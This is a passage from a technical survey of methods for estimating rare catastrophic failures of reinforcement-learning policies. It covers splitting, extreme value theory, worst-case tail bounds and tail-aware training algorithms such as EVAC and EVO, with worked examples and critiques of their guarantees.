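Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error on every system, although an error of 48% is still large for a safety estimate. The two racing policies had similar average rewards, 903 and 899, but the first was more than twice as likely to receive a reward of 150 or less.

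In the mountain car task, a controller drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified this controller for a starting velocity of zero, but Sinha and colleagues found that it could fail with tiny random starting velocities. The starting conditions that caused failure formed such an irregular region that the Markov chains moved through it poorly, and multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling.

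### Where splitting breaks down

Splitting requires a severity score that rises as a failure approaches, but the sensor fault in the running example occurs without warning. An evaluator could set levels at ordinary costs of 12, 15 and 18, but reaching them would take simulation time without making the fault any more likely. The final conditional probability would still be 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 episodes at the last level would contain 0.1 catastrophes on average.

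A score can also track one kind of failure well and miss another. Suppose failure A is a collision that develops through a series of ever closer approaches, and failure B occurs when a cracked wheel breaks. The wheel is cracked from the start in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, and it breaks in 9% of those. The severity score is distance from other vehicles, and the first level keeps the closest 10% of episodes.

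A first batch of 1,000 episodes contains one cracked wheel on average. The crack has no effect on distance until the wheel breaks, so an episode with a cracked wheel has only about a 10% chance of passing the first level. About 90% of the time, no cracked wheel remains in the sample. Every later restart then begins with a sound wheel, and the evaluator gets an estimate near 1 in 100,000 that omits B. Adding episodes at the later levels would measure A more precisely, but the estimate would still omit B. Larger first batches would help, as would a second set of runs that scores the condition of the wheels, but the evaluator would have to suspect the wheels first.

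## Extreme value theory: estimating costs beyond the data

Extreme value theory needs only a list of costs, whereas importance sampling and splitting require a simulator that the evaluator can alter or restart. The evaluator fits a curve to the highest costs and extends it past the largest one in the sample. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives a typical example, in which engineers use 200 years of New York wind records to estimate the speed that the wind will exceed only about once in 1,000 years.

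### The tail theorem

The method looks at how far costs exceed a tail cutoff, $u$. For an episode that costs more than $u$, the excess $C-u$ has the distribution

$$F_u(y) = \mathbb{P}(C-u\le y \mid C>u).$$

Balkema and de Haan in 1974, and Pickands in 1975, proved that for a wide class of cost distributions this approaches one family of curves as the cutoff rises. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution,

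$$G_{\xi,\sigma}(y)=\begin{cases}1-\left(1+\dfrac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, & \xi\neq 0,\\[2mm] 1-e^{-y/\sigma}, & \xi=0,\end{cases}$$

with a shape parameter $\xi$ and a scale $\sigma$. If $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost, which may be infinite, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that some function $\sigma(u)$ exists for which

$$\lim_{u\to c_{\max}}\ \sup_{0\le y<c_{\max}-u}\big|F_u(y)-G_{\xi,\sigma(u)}(y)\big| = 0.$$

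*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) states the theorem's condition in terms of maxima. If $M_n$ is the highest of $n$ independent costs, there must be constants $b_n$ and $a_n > 0$ for which the distribution of $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$ converges, as $n$ grows, to one that is not concentrated on a single value. The normal, exponential, uniform and Pareto distributions meet this condition. Some count distributions, such as the Poisson, do not, which matters when the cost is a number of collisions.

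The shape parameter $\xi$ determines how the curve continues. When $\xi$ is positive, the tail has no maximum, and the probability of an excess above $y$ falls roughly as $y^{-1/\xi}$. The variance is infinite if $\xi \geq 0.5$, and the mean and CVaR are infinite if $\xi \geq 1$. When $\xi$ is zero, the tail is exponential, so excesses become ten times rarer with every additional $2.3\sigma$ of cost. When $\xi$ is negative, costs cannot exceed $u+\sigma/|\xi|$.

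### From excesses to CVaR

The procedure that applies the theorem is known as peaks over threshold:

1. Choose a cutoff $u$ and keep the $k$ episodes, out of $n$, that cost more.
2. Subtract $u$ from each of these costs to get the excesses.
3. Fit $\xi$ and $\sigma$ to the excesses.
4. Compute CVaR from the fitted curve.

The third step often uses maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable. A simpler option matches the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses to those of the fitted distribution:

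$$\hat\xi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right),\qquad \hat\sigma=\frac{\bar Y}{2}\left(1+\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right).$$

This estimate of $\xi$ is always below 0.5, so it understates the shape of any heavier tail.

For the fourth step, let $s=(k/n)/(1-\alpha)$, the share of episodes above the cutoff divided by the share that CVaR averages. If $s$ is greater than 1, the cost that marks off the worst $1-\alpha$ of episodes lies above the cutoff, at

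$$v = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(s^{\xi}-1\right).$$

Costs above $v$ again follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with the same shape and a scale of $\sigma+\xi(v-u)$. The mean of such a distribution is its scale divided by $1-\xi$. Adding this mean to $v$ gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),$$

or $u+\sigma(1+\ln s)$ when $\xi=0$. The formula requires $\xi<1$.

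Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 episodes of a policy and 500 of them cost more than 50. The excesses average 12.5, with a standard deviation of 16.1, so the moment formulas give a shape of 0.2 and a scale of 10. At level 0.999, $s$ is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and CVaR is 137. The table shows how much CVaR depends on the shape when the scale stays at 10.

| Shape | Highest possible cost | CVaR at level 0.999 | CVaR at level 0.99999 |
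|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100 | 81 | 92 |
| 0 | none | 99 | 145 |
| 0.2 | none | 137 | 343 |
| 0.4 | none | 224 | 1,282 |

The last column gives the average cost of the worst 1 in 100,000 episodes, and a sample of 10,000 episodes would usually contain none of them. Raising the shape parameter from 0.2 to 0.4 nearly quadruples this average.

### The error in the shape

For a large number of excesses, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape has a standard error of about

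$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}},$$

according to Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. With 500 excesses and a shape of 0.2, this is 0.054, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.095 to 0.305. If the scale stays at 10, the corresponding values of CVaR run from 113 to 173 at level 0.999 and from 206 to 651 at level 0.99999. The actual uncertainty is a little smaller, because a fit that overestimates the shape tends to underestimate the scale. The range is also lopsided, with much more room above the estimate than below it. Belzile and Davison warn that the estimates can have a large bias in small samples.

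An evaluator could also estimate CVaR at level 0.999 without fitting a curve, by averaging the ten highest costs. If the shape is 0.2, that average has a standard error of about 14, compared with about 12 for the fitted curve. The fit helps more when the tail is heavier. At a shape of 0.4, the standard error is about 62 for the average and about 36 for the fitted curve. These gains are slight to moderate at levels the sample covers. The main reason to fit a curve is to estimate CVaR at levels the sample doesn't cover, where the result depends on whether the curve has the right form.

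### Choosing the cutoff

A low cutoff gives the fit more data, but it includes ordinary costs that may not follow the limiting curve and so bias the shape estimate. Raising the cutoff reduces this bias but leaves fewer excesses to fit. If the evaluator in the example raised it until only 50 episodes exceeded it, the standard error of the shape would grow to 0.17. The 95% interval would then run from −0.13 to 0.53, so the tail could have either a maximum cost or infinite variance.

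The bias can persist at any practical cutoff. For normally distributed costs the limiting shape is zero, but Belzile and Davison point out that convergence is so slow that fits in practice give a negative shape, which implies a maximum cost even though the normal distribution has none.

A common way to choose is to plot the average excess against the cutoff. Above a cutoff where the generalized Pareto distribution holds, the average excess over any higher cutoff $v$ is

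$$\frac{\sigma+\xi(v-u)}{1-\xi},$$

which is a straight line in $v$. In the example it starts at 12.5 and rises by 0.25 for each unit of cutoff. The evaluator looks for the point where the plot becomes straight, though few excesses remain at the high end and the plot is noisy there.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods and found none entirely satisfactory. They applied many of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. Fourteen methods based on the generalized Pareto distribution kept between 34 and 663 totals. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 0.24 for the shape parameter and from 108 to 125 mm for the daily rainfall exceeded once in 100 years. The agreement between the rainfall estimates offers limited reassurance, because estimating a 100-year level from a 139-year record requires little extrapolation. Methods that mostly used an estimator designed for heavy tails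 gave 100-year estimates from 48 to 348 mm.

Algorithms that refit the tail many times, as some methods for training policies do, need an automatic choice. Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, fit the distribution at a series of rising cutoffs and test each fit. They recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the observed excesses with the fitted curve and gives extra weight to the tails. Each test yields a p-value, $p_i$, and their preferred rule rejects the first $k$ cutoffs for the largest $k$ that satisfies

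$$-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(1-p_i)\le 0.05.$$

The rule then selects the next cutoff. In a simulation with 50 candidate cutoffs, where the 34th was correct, it rejected a median of 33 of them. Stopping at the first fit that passed rejected a median of 29, which let contaminated data into the fit. The rule's guarantee assumes independent tests, but the tests reuse the same high costs. Bader and colleagues acknowledge this but found reasonable error rates in simulation, while Belzile and Davison stress that the proof no longer applies.

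A fit that passes such a test may still be wrong. Bader and colleagues drew samples from an equal mixture of two generalized Pareto distributions, one with shape 0 and one with shape 0.4. With 400 excesses, the Anderson–Darling test rejected a single generalized Pareto fit only 10.8% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a correct fit, so it barely distinguished the two cases. The most extreme costs in the mixture come almost entirely from the heavier-tailed component, and a fit that averages the two components can be badly wrong at those levels. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), who rely on the same kind of selection in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, also caution that failing to reject the fit does not make it exact.

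### A catastrophe outside the fitted tail

Suppose the ordinary costs in the running example are spread evenly between 0 and 20. An evaluator runs 1,000 episodes, sees no catastrophe and sets the cutoff at 19, which about 50 episodes exceed. Their excesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is exactly a generalized Pareto distribution with shape −1 and scale 1, and its maximum cost is

$$19+\frac{1}{1}=20.$$

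The formula then gives a CVaR of 19.9 at level 0.99, when the true value is about 10,000. Raising the level doesn't help, because the formula can't give a CVaR above 20. A goodness-of-fit test is unlikely to reject the fit, because the fitted distribution describes ordinary costs perfectly. The standard error of the shape parameter doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures only how precisely the sample determines the tail of ordinary costs.

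The theorem still holds for this policy, because it describes what happens as the cutoff approaches the highest possible cost, which here is 1,000,020. Above a cutoff of 1,000,000, the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution. But an evaluator could fit that tail only after seeing many catastrophes, and would then have little need to extrapolate. A fit at a lower cutoff extrapolates from the mechanism that produced the sampled costs. The catastrophe comes from a different mechanism, a sensor fault, and ordinary costs carry no information about how often that fault happens or how much damage it does.

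The fit is still poor when the sample includes a single catastrophe. With 50 ordinary excesses and one of about 1,000,000, the moment formulas give a shape of 0.49 and a scale of about 10,000. The resulting CVaR at level 0.99 is about 68,000, almost seven times too high. This failure is easy to detect, because the fitted curve puts only about 1 in 10,000 excesses below 1, while 50 of the 51 excesses in the sample are below 1.

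Estimates can be wrong even when the second mechanism appears often. Blanchet and Murthy simulated 2,000 costs from a heavy-tailed distribution and added 50 to every cost above 5, which left no costs between 5 and 55 and about 17% above 55. They then estimated the cost that only 1 in 1,000 exceeds, whose true value is about 584. They first split the sample into blocks and fitted a related distribution to the highest cost in each. For most block sizes, the 95% interval lay far below the true value. The peaks-over-threshold estimate was also unstable as the cutoff changed.

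### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doubts the fitted tail can compute the worst result over a set of possible tails. The width of the resulting bound depends on how the evaluator defines the set.

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, drop the generalized Pareto form and assume only that the probability density is convex beyond some point, so that it falls more and more slowly. All common textbook distributions are convex far enough out. They use the data to estimate the density at that point, its slope and the total probability beyond it, then search for the convex tail that matches these three numbers and maximizes a chosen quantity. The search is manageable because the worst tail always consists of at most three straight segments, or is the limit of such tails as the last segment stretches to infinity. Because the tail can stretch without limit, the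 method works only for bounded quantities, such as a probability or a capped loss. The bound on an uncapped expected cost would generally be infinite.

They tested the method on samples of 200 values from a lognormal distribution, estimating the probability that a value falls in a given interval. Each generalized Pareto fit used about 24 excesses.

| Interval | True probability | Convex bound: average size | Convex bound: how often valid | Pareto fit: average upper limit | Pareto fit: how often valid |
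|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.21% | 4.8 times the truth | 94% | 1.8 times | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.012% | 36 times | 100% | 4.6 times | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.00035% | about 660 times | 100% | 30 times | 37% |

Both methods were meant to give upper limits that hold 95% of the time. The fitted curve gave much smaller limits that were often too low, while the convex bound was nearly always valid but much too loose far from the data. In a second test, Lam and Mottet used 2,156 Danish fire losses to price an insurance contract that pays the part of a loss above 50 million kroner, up to 150 million. Only seven of the losses exceeded 50 million. The upper limit on the average payment was 0.23 million kroner with the fitted curve and 1.99 million with the convex bound. They recommend the fitted curve for an order-of-magnitude estimate and the convex bound for anyone who needs a guarantee.

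The convexity assumption rules out a second bump in the density. The catastrophe in the running example is such a bump, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Blanchet and Murthy keep the fitted distribution and consider every distribution within a certain distance, $r$, of it. They measure distance by Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable degree $a\ge 1$ that compares how much probability two distributions give to the same outcomes. For degree 2, an event to which the fit gives probability $p$ can have a worst-case probability of

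$$p+\sqrt{(e^{r}-1)\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $r=0.05$, a probability of 1 in 100 can rise about threefold, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 can rise about 73-fold. In a test on 48 years of English rainfall, the 100-year level was 99 mm according to the fitted curve. The bound with these settings was about 132 mm, a level that rainfall would exceed only about once in 700 years according to the same curve.

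The degree matters more than the distance for the far tail. Whatever the value of $r$, the worst-case tail has shape

$$\xi^*=\frac{a}{a-1}\,\xi.$$

Degree 2 therefore doubles the fitted shape, so any fitted shape above 0.5 gives an infinite worst-case CVaR. Degree 1 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice in such work. If the fitted shape is positive, degree 1 allows tails with an infinite mean for every $r$ above zero. Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing the degree so that $\xi^*$ matches the upper end of the confidence interval for the shape. In the earlier example, where that upper end is 0.305, this gives a degree of about 2.9. For their simulated costs with a gap, they set $\xi^*$ to 1 because they knew the mean was finite. The bound stayed above the true value for every block size, although it was very conservative for small blocks.

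But if $p$ is zero, the worst-case probability is also zero. A fit with a negative shape parameter assigns zero probability to costs above its maximum, and so does any distribution within a finite Rényi divergence of it. In the running example, the worst-case CVaR after a clean sample is therefore at most 20.

Wasserstein distance does allow for costs beyond the fitted maximum. It is the smallest average shift in costs that turns one distribution into the other. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, show that for heavy-tailed fits with a finite mean, the worst-case probability of a cost above $x$, over all distributions within distance $r$ of the fit, is approximately $r/x$ for large $x$. This approximation doesn't depend on the fitted shape, so most of the information in the fit is lost.

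In the running example, the distance between the ordinary costs and the true distribution is 100, the amount that catastrophes add to the expected cost. With $r=100$, the worst-case expected cost is 110 and the worst-case CVaR at level 0.99 is about 10,020, both almost exactly right. With $r=1$, they are 11 and about 120. An evaluator cannot learn the correct distance from a clean sample, but one who knows that a catastrophe costs at most 1,000,000 can take a distance from the $3/n$ rule, which gives 3,000 after 1,000 clean episodes. The bound on the expected cost is then 3,010, the same as without a fitted tail, and the bound on CVaR is about 300,000.

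## Training policies against a fitted tail

A fitted tail can guide training as well as evaluation. The algorithm fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the costliest episodes in a batch and changes the policy to lower the risk that the fitted curve implies. In a batch of 2,000 episodes, a curve fitted above the 90th percentile uses 200 costs, whereas the alternative of averaging the worst 0.2% uses only four. The extra data help only if moderately bad episodes carry information about the worst ones.

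### A tail inside the critic

An early version is the extreme valued actor-critic, or EVAC, which Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*. For each state and action, its critic predicts a whole distribution of future returns, stored as quantiles. EVAC reverses the sign of rewards, so high values are bad. It keeps the ordinary quantiles up to a cutoff at level 0.96 and replaces the rest with a generalized Pareto distribution whose shape and scale depend on the state and action. Each update has four steps:

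1. Draw a value for the next state and action. With probability 0.96 it comes from the quantiles below the cutoff, and otherwise it is the cutoff plus a random excess from the fitted distribution.
2. Discount this value, add the current step's reward and train the quantiles on the result.
3. Draw values from the critic's quantiles above the cutoff and refit the shape and scale to their excesses by maximum likelihood.
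4. Change the policy to improve the CVaR of the predicted distribution, at level 0.95 in most experiments.

Step 3 fits the tail to the critic's own predictions, not to observed returns. The fit can smooth the critic's tail, but a catastrophe that never occurred in training cannot affect the critic or the fit.

Somayaji NS and colleagues argue that the fitted tail makes extreme quantiles less noisy. For a cutoff at level $\eta$ and a quantile at level $\eta+t$, their formulas imply that the variance falls by a factor of

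$$\frac{\eta+t}{t},$$

which is 33 for the 0.99 quantile. But the derivation assumes that the cutoff is known exactly, and it gives both estimators the same number of samples, although only 4% of samples exceed the cutoff. Counting only those samples reduces the factor to 1.3, and that remainder comes from treating the cutoff as known. The comparison also leaves out the main advantage of a fitted curve, which is that two parameters take less data to estimate than many separate quantiles.

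The experimental results are stronger. In three simulated locomotion tasks, every step an agent spent beyond a speed or tilt limit had a 5% chance of a penalty of 30 or 50 points. EVAC agents spent 2.9% to 3.7% of their steps beyond the limit, compared with 11% to 56% for three other risk-averse algorithms. They earned almost as much as the best competitor on one task, but 173 points against 588 on another.

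With a 5% chance of a penalty per step, an agent that spends 20 steps beyond the limit has a 64% chance of at least one penalty, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. Somayaji NS and colleagues nevertheless classify this penalty as an extremely rare risk in their conference slides. EVAC did worse as penalties became rarer. On the task with a speed limit, its agents broke the limit in 1.1% of steps when the penalty probability was 10%, 2.9% when it was 5% and 6.4% when it was 3%, the lowest rate tested. The differences between training runs were large, but the trend suggests that EVAC may do even worse when the probability is 1 in 10,000.

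The cutoff mattered even more. Lowering it from level 0.96 to 0.90 raised the share of steps above the speed limit from 2.9% to 35%. But the policy trained with the lower cutoff had the better CVaR score, 184 against 157, so a developer would not have spotted the bad cutoff from the score.

### Gradients of a fitted CVaR

Davar and colleagues fit the tail to observed episode costs instead of a critic's predictions. Their policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes, chooses a cutoff automatically and computes CVaR by the peaks-over-threshold formula. To find out how the policy's parameters affect this estimate, it changes one parameter at a time by a small amount $\epsilon$ and computes

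$$\frac{\hat J(\theta+\epsilon e_i)-\hat J(\theta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\hat J$ is the fitted CVaR and $e_i$ selects the $i$th parameter. Each changed policy needs its own batch, so a policy with $p$ parameters requires $p+1$ batches per update. The simulator reuses the same random numbers and the same cutoff for all of them, which removes much of the noise from the difference.

They first tested the method on an ideal case, in which costs exactly followed the generalized Pareto distribution that the method fits, with one parameter controlling the scale. At level 0.998 and with 2,000 episodes per update, the method found the best value of that parameter faster than a method that averaged the four worst costs. The advantage was greatest for the heaviest tail, which had a shape of 0.8.

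In the second test, a bank has sold a stock option and trades to offset the amount it may have to pay. The policy's only parameter was how much of one kind of price risk to offset by buying other options. Simulating a million price paths for each of several values showed that about 0.60 gave the best CVaR at level 0.999. With 1,000 paths per update, training with the fitted tail came much closer to that value than training with the ordinary estimate, which depends on a single path at that sample size. The difference was smaller with 10,000 paths. Neither method converged to the best value, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

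Finite differences require one batch per parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's network has nearly 10,000 parameters, so they instead use automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing all of a network's gradients at once. It traces each parameter's effect through the costs, the excesses, their mean and variance, the fitted shape and finally CVaR.

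Their formula becomes simpler once the moment estimates are inserted. If $\bar Y$ is the mean excess over the cutoff $u$, and $s$ is the share of episodes above the cutoff divided by $1-\alpha$, then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = u+\bar Y\left(1+\frac{s^{\hat\xi}-1}{\hat\xi}\right).$$

The algorithm restricts the fitted shape $\hat\xi$ to values from 0 to just under 1/2. It needs the upper limit because the moment estimator matches a variance, which must be finite. The upper limit also caps the CVaR estimate. With 5% of episodes above the cutoff and a CVaR level of 0.999, $s$ is 50, and the estimate cannot be more than about 13 mean excesses above the cutoff, however heavy the true tail is.

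The lower limit prevents the fitted tail from having a maximum cost. In the running example, it would raise the fitted shape from −1 to 0, but the estimated CVaR at level 0.99 would rise only from 19.9 to 20.3, while the true value is about 10,000.

If no candidate cutoff passes the goodness-of-fit test, the algorithm uses the empirical average of the worst costs instead. This is sensible when the fit is poor, but it removes the benefit of the fitted tail in some of the cases that matter most. For example, a batch of 1,000 ordinary episodes and one catastrophe should fail the test, and the policy update would then depend almost entirely on that catastrophe.

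### The frozen cutoff

The cutoff and the list of episodes above it stay fixed during differentiation. Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that automatic differentiation then gives the exact gradient of the sample estimate, provided no cost lies exactly on the cutoff. They note that this does not establish convergence to the gradient of the true CVaR.

A simple case shows how far apart these gradients can be. Suppose costs have an exponential tail, $s$ is 50, and a change in the policy adds one unit to every cost. The true CVaR rises by one unit. In reality, some episodes just below the cutoff would cross it, and their small excesses would keep the mean excess where it was. With the list of episodes frozen, the mean excess rises by one unit instead. If the fitted shape is at its lower limit of 0, the computed gradient is

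$$1+\ln 50 \approx 4.9,$$

almost five times too large. If the fitted shape is just above 0, the gradient is about −2.7, which has the wrong sign. The excesses have grown without becoming more spread out, and the moment formula interprets this as a lighter tail. The finite-difference method avoids this bias because it recounts the episodes above the cutoff after each change.

Training still succeeded in a two-parameter test with a shape parameter of 0.4 and a known best policy at (2, −1). The algorithm started from (4, −3) and reached about (1.99, −0.99) after 100 updates. The empirical CVaR method followed a similar path, so the test shows that the new gradient can work but does not establish that it works better than the empirical method.

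### Hedging against price jumps

The main experiment of Pérez Mendoza and Godin again concerns a stock option. The share price starts at 100, and the option pays the amount by which the price exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The price moves modestly from day to day but jumps on average once in ten years, typically rising by about half. A neural network sets the number of shares held each day, and the cost of an episode is the hedging error left at the end. Pérez Mendoza and Godin train two otherwise identical networks to minimise CVaR at level 0.999, estimating it with the fitted tail for one and the empirical average for the other.

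Across four training runs, validation CVaR fell faster with the fitted tail during the first 15 passes through the training data, and the runs differed less from each other. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then compared policies on 100,000 ordinary market paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts before hedging.

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, empirical CVaR | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Worst 0.1% of market paths, empirical CVaR | Worst 0.1% of market paths, fitted tail |
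|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The policies perform similarly on ordinary paths, but on the extreme paths training against the fitted tail reduces the mean error by 43% and the 95th percentile by 28%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not show an equal reduction in unconditional risk. The extreme paths make up only 0.1% of the market's paths, so a reduction of 7.46 in their mean error lowers the overall mean by less than 0.01.

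It also does not imply an equal reduction in CVaR, the training objective. CVaR at level 0.999 averages the worst 0.1% of each policy's own errors, which may not occur on the paths with the largest payouts. A policy can do better on those paths and worse on others, which would be consistent with the similar validation results.

The gap between the policies persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths, and neither method improved steadily with more paths. At level 0.999, the empirical average uses 50 paths from the smallest set and 400 from the largest. That eightfold increase should have narrowed the gap if a shortage of extreme paths were the only reason for the empirical average's weaker performance, so the different gradients may explain part of the result.

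The algorithm also had many examples of the underlying danger to train on. A jump occurs in roughly 2.5% of paths, so even the smallest training set contains about 1,200 paths with one. The fitted tail had to extrapolate from common jumps to unusually damaging ones, a problem that suits extreme value theory. In the running example, there would be no smaller sensor faults to extrapolate from.

### A tail margin on the cost limit

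The methods so far minimise tail risk without a separate cost limit. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a fitted tail to a constrained problem. They aim to keep a high quantile of the episode cost, rather than its average, below the limit $d$. Their algorithm, EVO, builds on constrained policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in each update.

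EVO uses the average cost as its tail cutoff. If $k$ of $n$ samples cost more than the average, it fits a generalized Pareto distribution to their excesses and computes a margin

$$m=\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(1-\frac{\nu n}{k}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right],$$

where $\nu$ sets how far into the tail the constraint reaches. The policy must then satisfy

$$J_C(\pi)+m\le d.$$

For example, if 40% of episodes cost more than the average and $\nu$ is 0.3, the constraint is meant to keep all but 10% of episodes below the limit. In practice, this is an expected-cost constraint with a stricter limit, $d-m$, and the fitted tail determines how much stricter the limit is.

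The tail theorem describes excesses over a cutoff as that cutoff approaches the highest possible cost, so it does little to justify a cutoff at the average. If costs follow an exponential distribution, for example, about 37% of them exceed the mean, so most of the data for such a fit come from fairly ordinary episodes. Gao and colleagues show that the generalized Pareto distribution fits their training data better than a normal distribution by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions, so it is a poor measure of fit at the most extreme costs, where both curves are close to 1.

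The size of the margin depends on the average cost in a second way. EVO adjusts $\nu$ by the rule

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \nu+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. This resembles the update of a Lagrange multiplier. Whenever the average cost is below the limit, $\nu$ falls and the constraint reaches less far into the tail. If the average stays below the limit for long enough, $\nu$ reaches zero, the margin disappears and only the expected-cost constraint remains. A policy with an average cost of 19 and an average of 139 in its worst tenth of episodes, like the one Tetteh and Fleming measured, would therefore cause EVO to relax its tail constraint.

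In the running example, ordinary costs average 10, and half of them exceed that average by at most 10. The margin is then at most 10 and the constrained quantity at most 20, so the policy satisfies the constraint after every batch that contains no catastrophe. Even a perfect fit might not solve this, because a quantile constraint permits any catastrophe that occurs in a smaller share of episodes than the constraint leaves out.

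### Replaying and reusing extreme samples

EVO replays stored samples with unusual rewards or costs more often. It fits one tail to rewards and another to costs, finds each sample's quantile level in both, and adds the two levels to get a priority. The chance of replaying a sample is proportional to its priority. In an ablation, removing these priorities worsened performance. But a quantile level cannot exceed 1, so a cost of a million gets almost the same priority as the highest ordinary cost.

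As training succeeds, extreme costs become scarcer, and Gao and colleagues supplement them with samples from earlier policies. Importance sampling would keep each old cost as it was and count it more or less heavily according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. The equation for EVO instead multiplies the cost itself by the probability ratio:

$$C'=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\,C,$$

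where $\pi_0$ is the earlier policy. This gives the right average but the wrong tail. Suppose a single action costs 100, the old policy chose it 10% of the time and the new policy chooses it 5% of the time. All other actions cost nothing. The ratio is 0.5, so the equation turns the old data into costs of 50 that occur 10% of the time. The average is 5, as it should be, but the highest cost is half its true value. The tail fit uses those altered costs.

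The equation also applies the ratio for one action to a cumulative cost, which depends on later actions too. Gao and colleagues found that fits varied more without old samples, which supports reusing those samples, but lower variance does not make the fitted tail correct.

Gao and colleagues report that EVO met the constraint on one navigation task when it fitted the tail to 10 samples, and on another with about 20. The large-sample standard error gives a 95% interval of about −0.33 to 0.73 for a shape estimated at 0.2 from 20 excesses. The algorithm can still work with such an uncertain fit because almost any positive margin pushes the average cost further below the limit, so its success with 10 samples is weak evidence that it has learned the shape of the tail.

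### The meaning of zero violation

Gao and colleagues describe EVO as a method with zero constraint violations. Their main theorem concerns the expected cost after an update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d-m+\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the action probabilities have changed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one. If the margin $m$ is at least $\Delta$, the new policy's expected cost is within the limit, though individual episodes can still exceed it.

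The required margin can also exceed the entire cost limit. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit on policy changes that allows an average $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ of up to about 0.07. With these settings, $\Delta$ can be as large as 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.02, the required margin is 28, while the cost limit is 25. These are worst-case figures, and actual updates may be much safer, but the theorem does not explain the low costs in the experiments unless the policy changes were far smaller than the limit allowed.

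A second theorem does address the probability that an episode exceeds the limit. If a share $1-\mu$ of episodes costs more than the average and $\nu_0$ is the value of $\nu$ that gives the required margin, it bounds this probability by

$$1-\mu-\nu_0.$$

With 37% of episodes above the average and $\nu_0$ equal to 0.10, up to 27% of episodes could violate the limit. The proof also treats the fitted distribution as exact and applies it to the total cost as well as to the excesses.

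The plots use "zero violation" in another sense, to mean that average cost stays below the limit of 25. Gao and colleagues trained EVO on simulated robots, using four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium and four locomotion tasks from Safety MuJoCo. They ran each experiment with six random seeds, for 10 million steps per run. The curves show average cost, with a band for the standard deviation. EVO's average fell below the limit and stayed there, even on navigation tasks where the initial policy exceeded it. Constrained policy optimization exceeded the limit on one of those tasks, and a method that models the cost distribution as normal exceeded it on two others. EVO's rewards were competitive.

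These are good results for average cost, but they do not show how many episodes broke the limit. Gao and colleagues counted these episodes to compute a combined score, which divides average reward by the violation rate plus a small constant. EVO had the best score on seven of the eight tasks, but the violation rate cannot be determined from the score alone.

Costs in these benchmarks are also frequent and small. In the locomotion tasks, each step above the speed limit incurs a cost of 1, so no single step can be catastrophic, and a cost limit of 25 allows 25 such steps in an episode of up to 1,000. In the navigation tasks, the initial policy already exceeds the cost limit, so training starts with many violations to learn from. EVO's results therefore show how it controls common costs, although its stated purpose is to prevent rare ones with severe consequences.

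Tetteh and Fleming's experiments suggest that a simpler method may be enough for some of these tasks. On two locomotion tasks, Lagrangian methods with a stricter average-cost limit brought the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes below 25 while keeping a high reward, although each comparison used only one seed. But on a navigation task where a robot must reach a goal among hazards, none of the 16 stronger constraint settings they tried, including some that tracked the tail directly, brought the worst tenth within the limit. As the penalties increased, reward fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. They did not test EVO, whose published curves for a version of the same task show only the average.

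## Adversarial failure search

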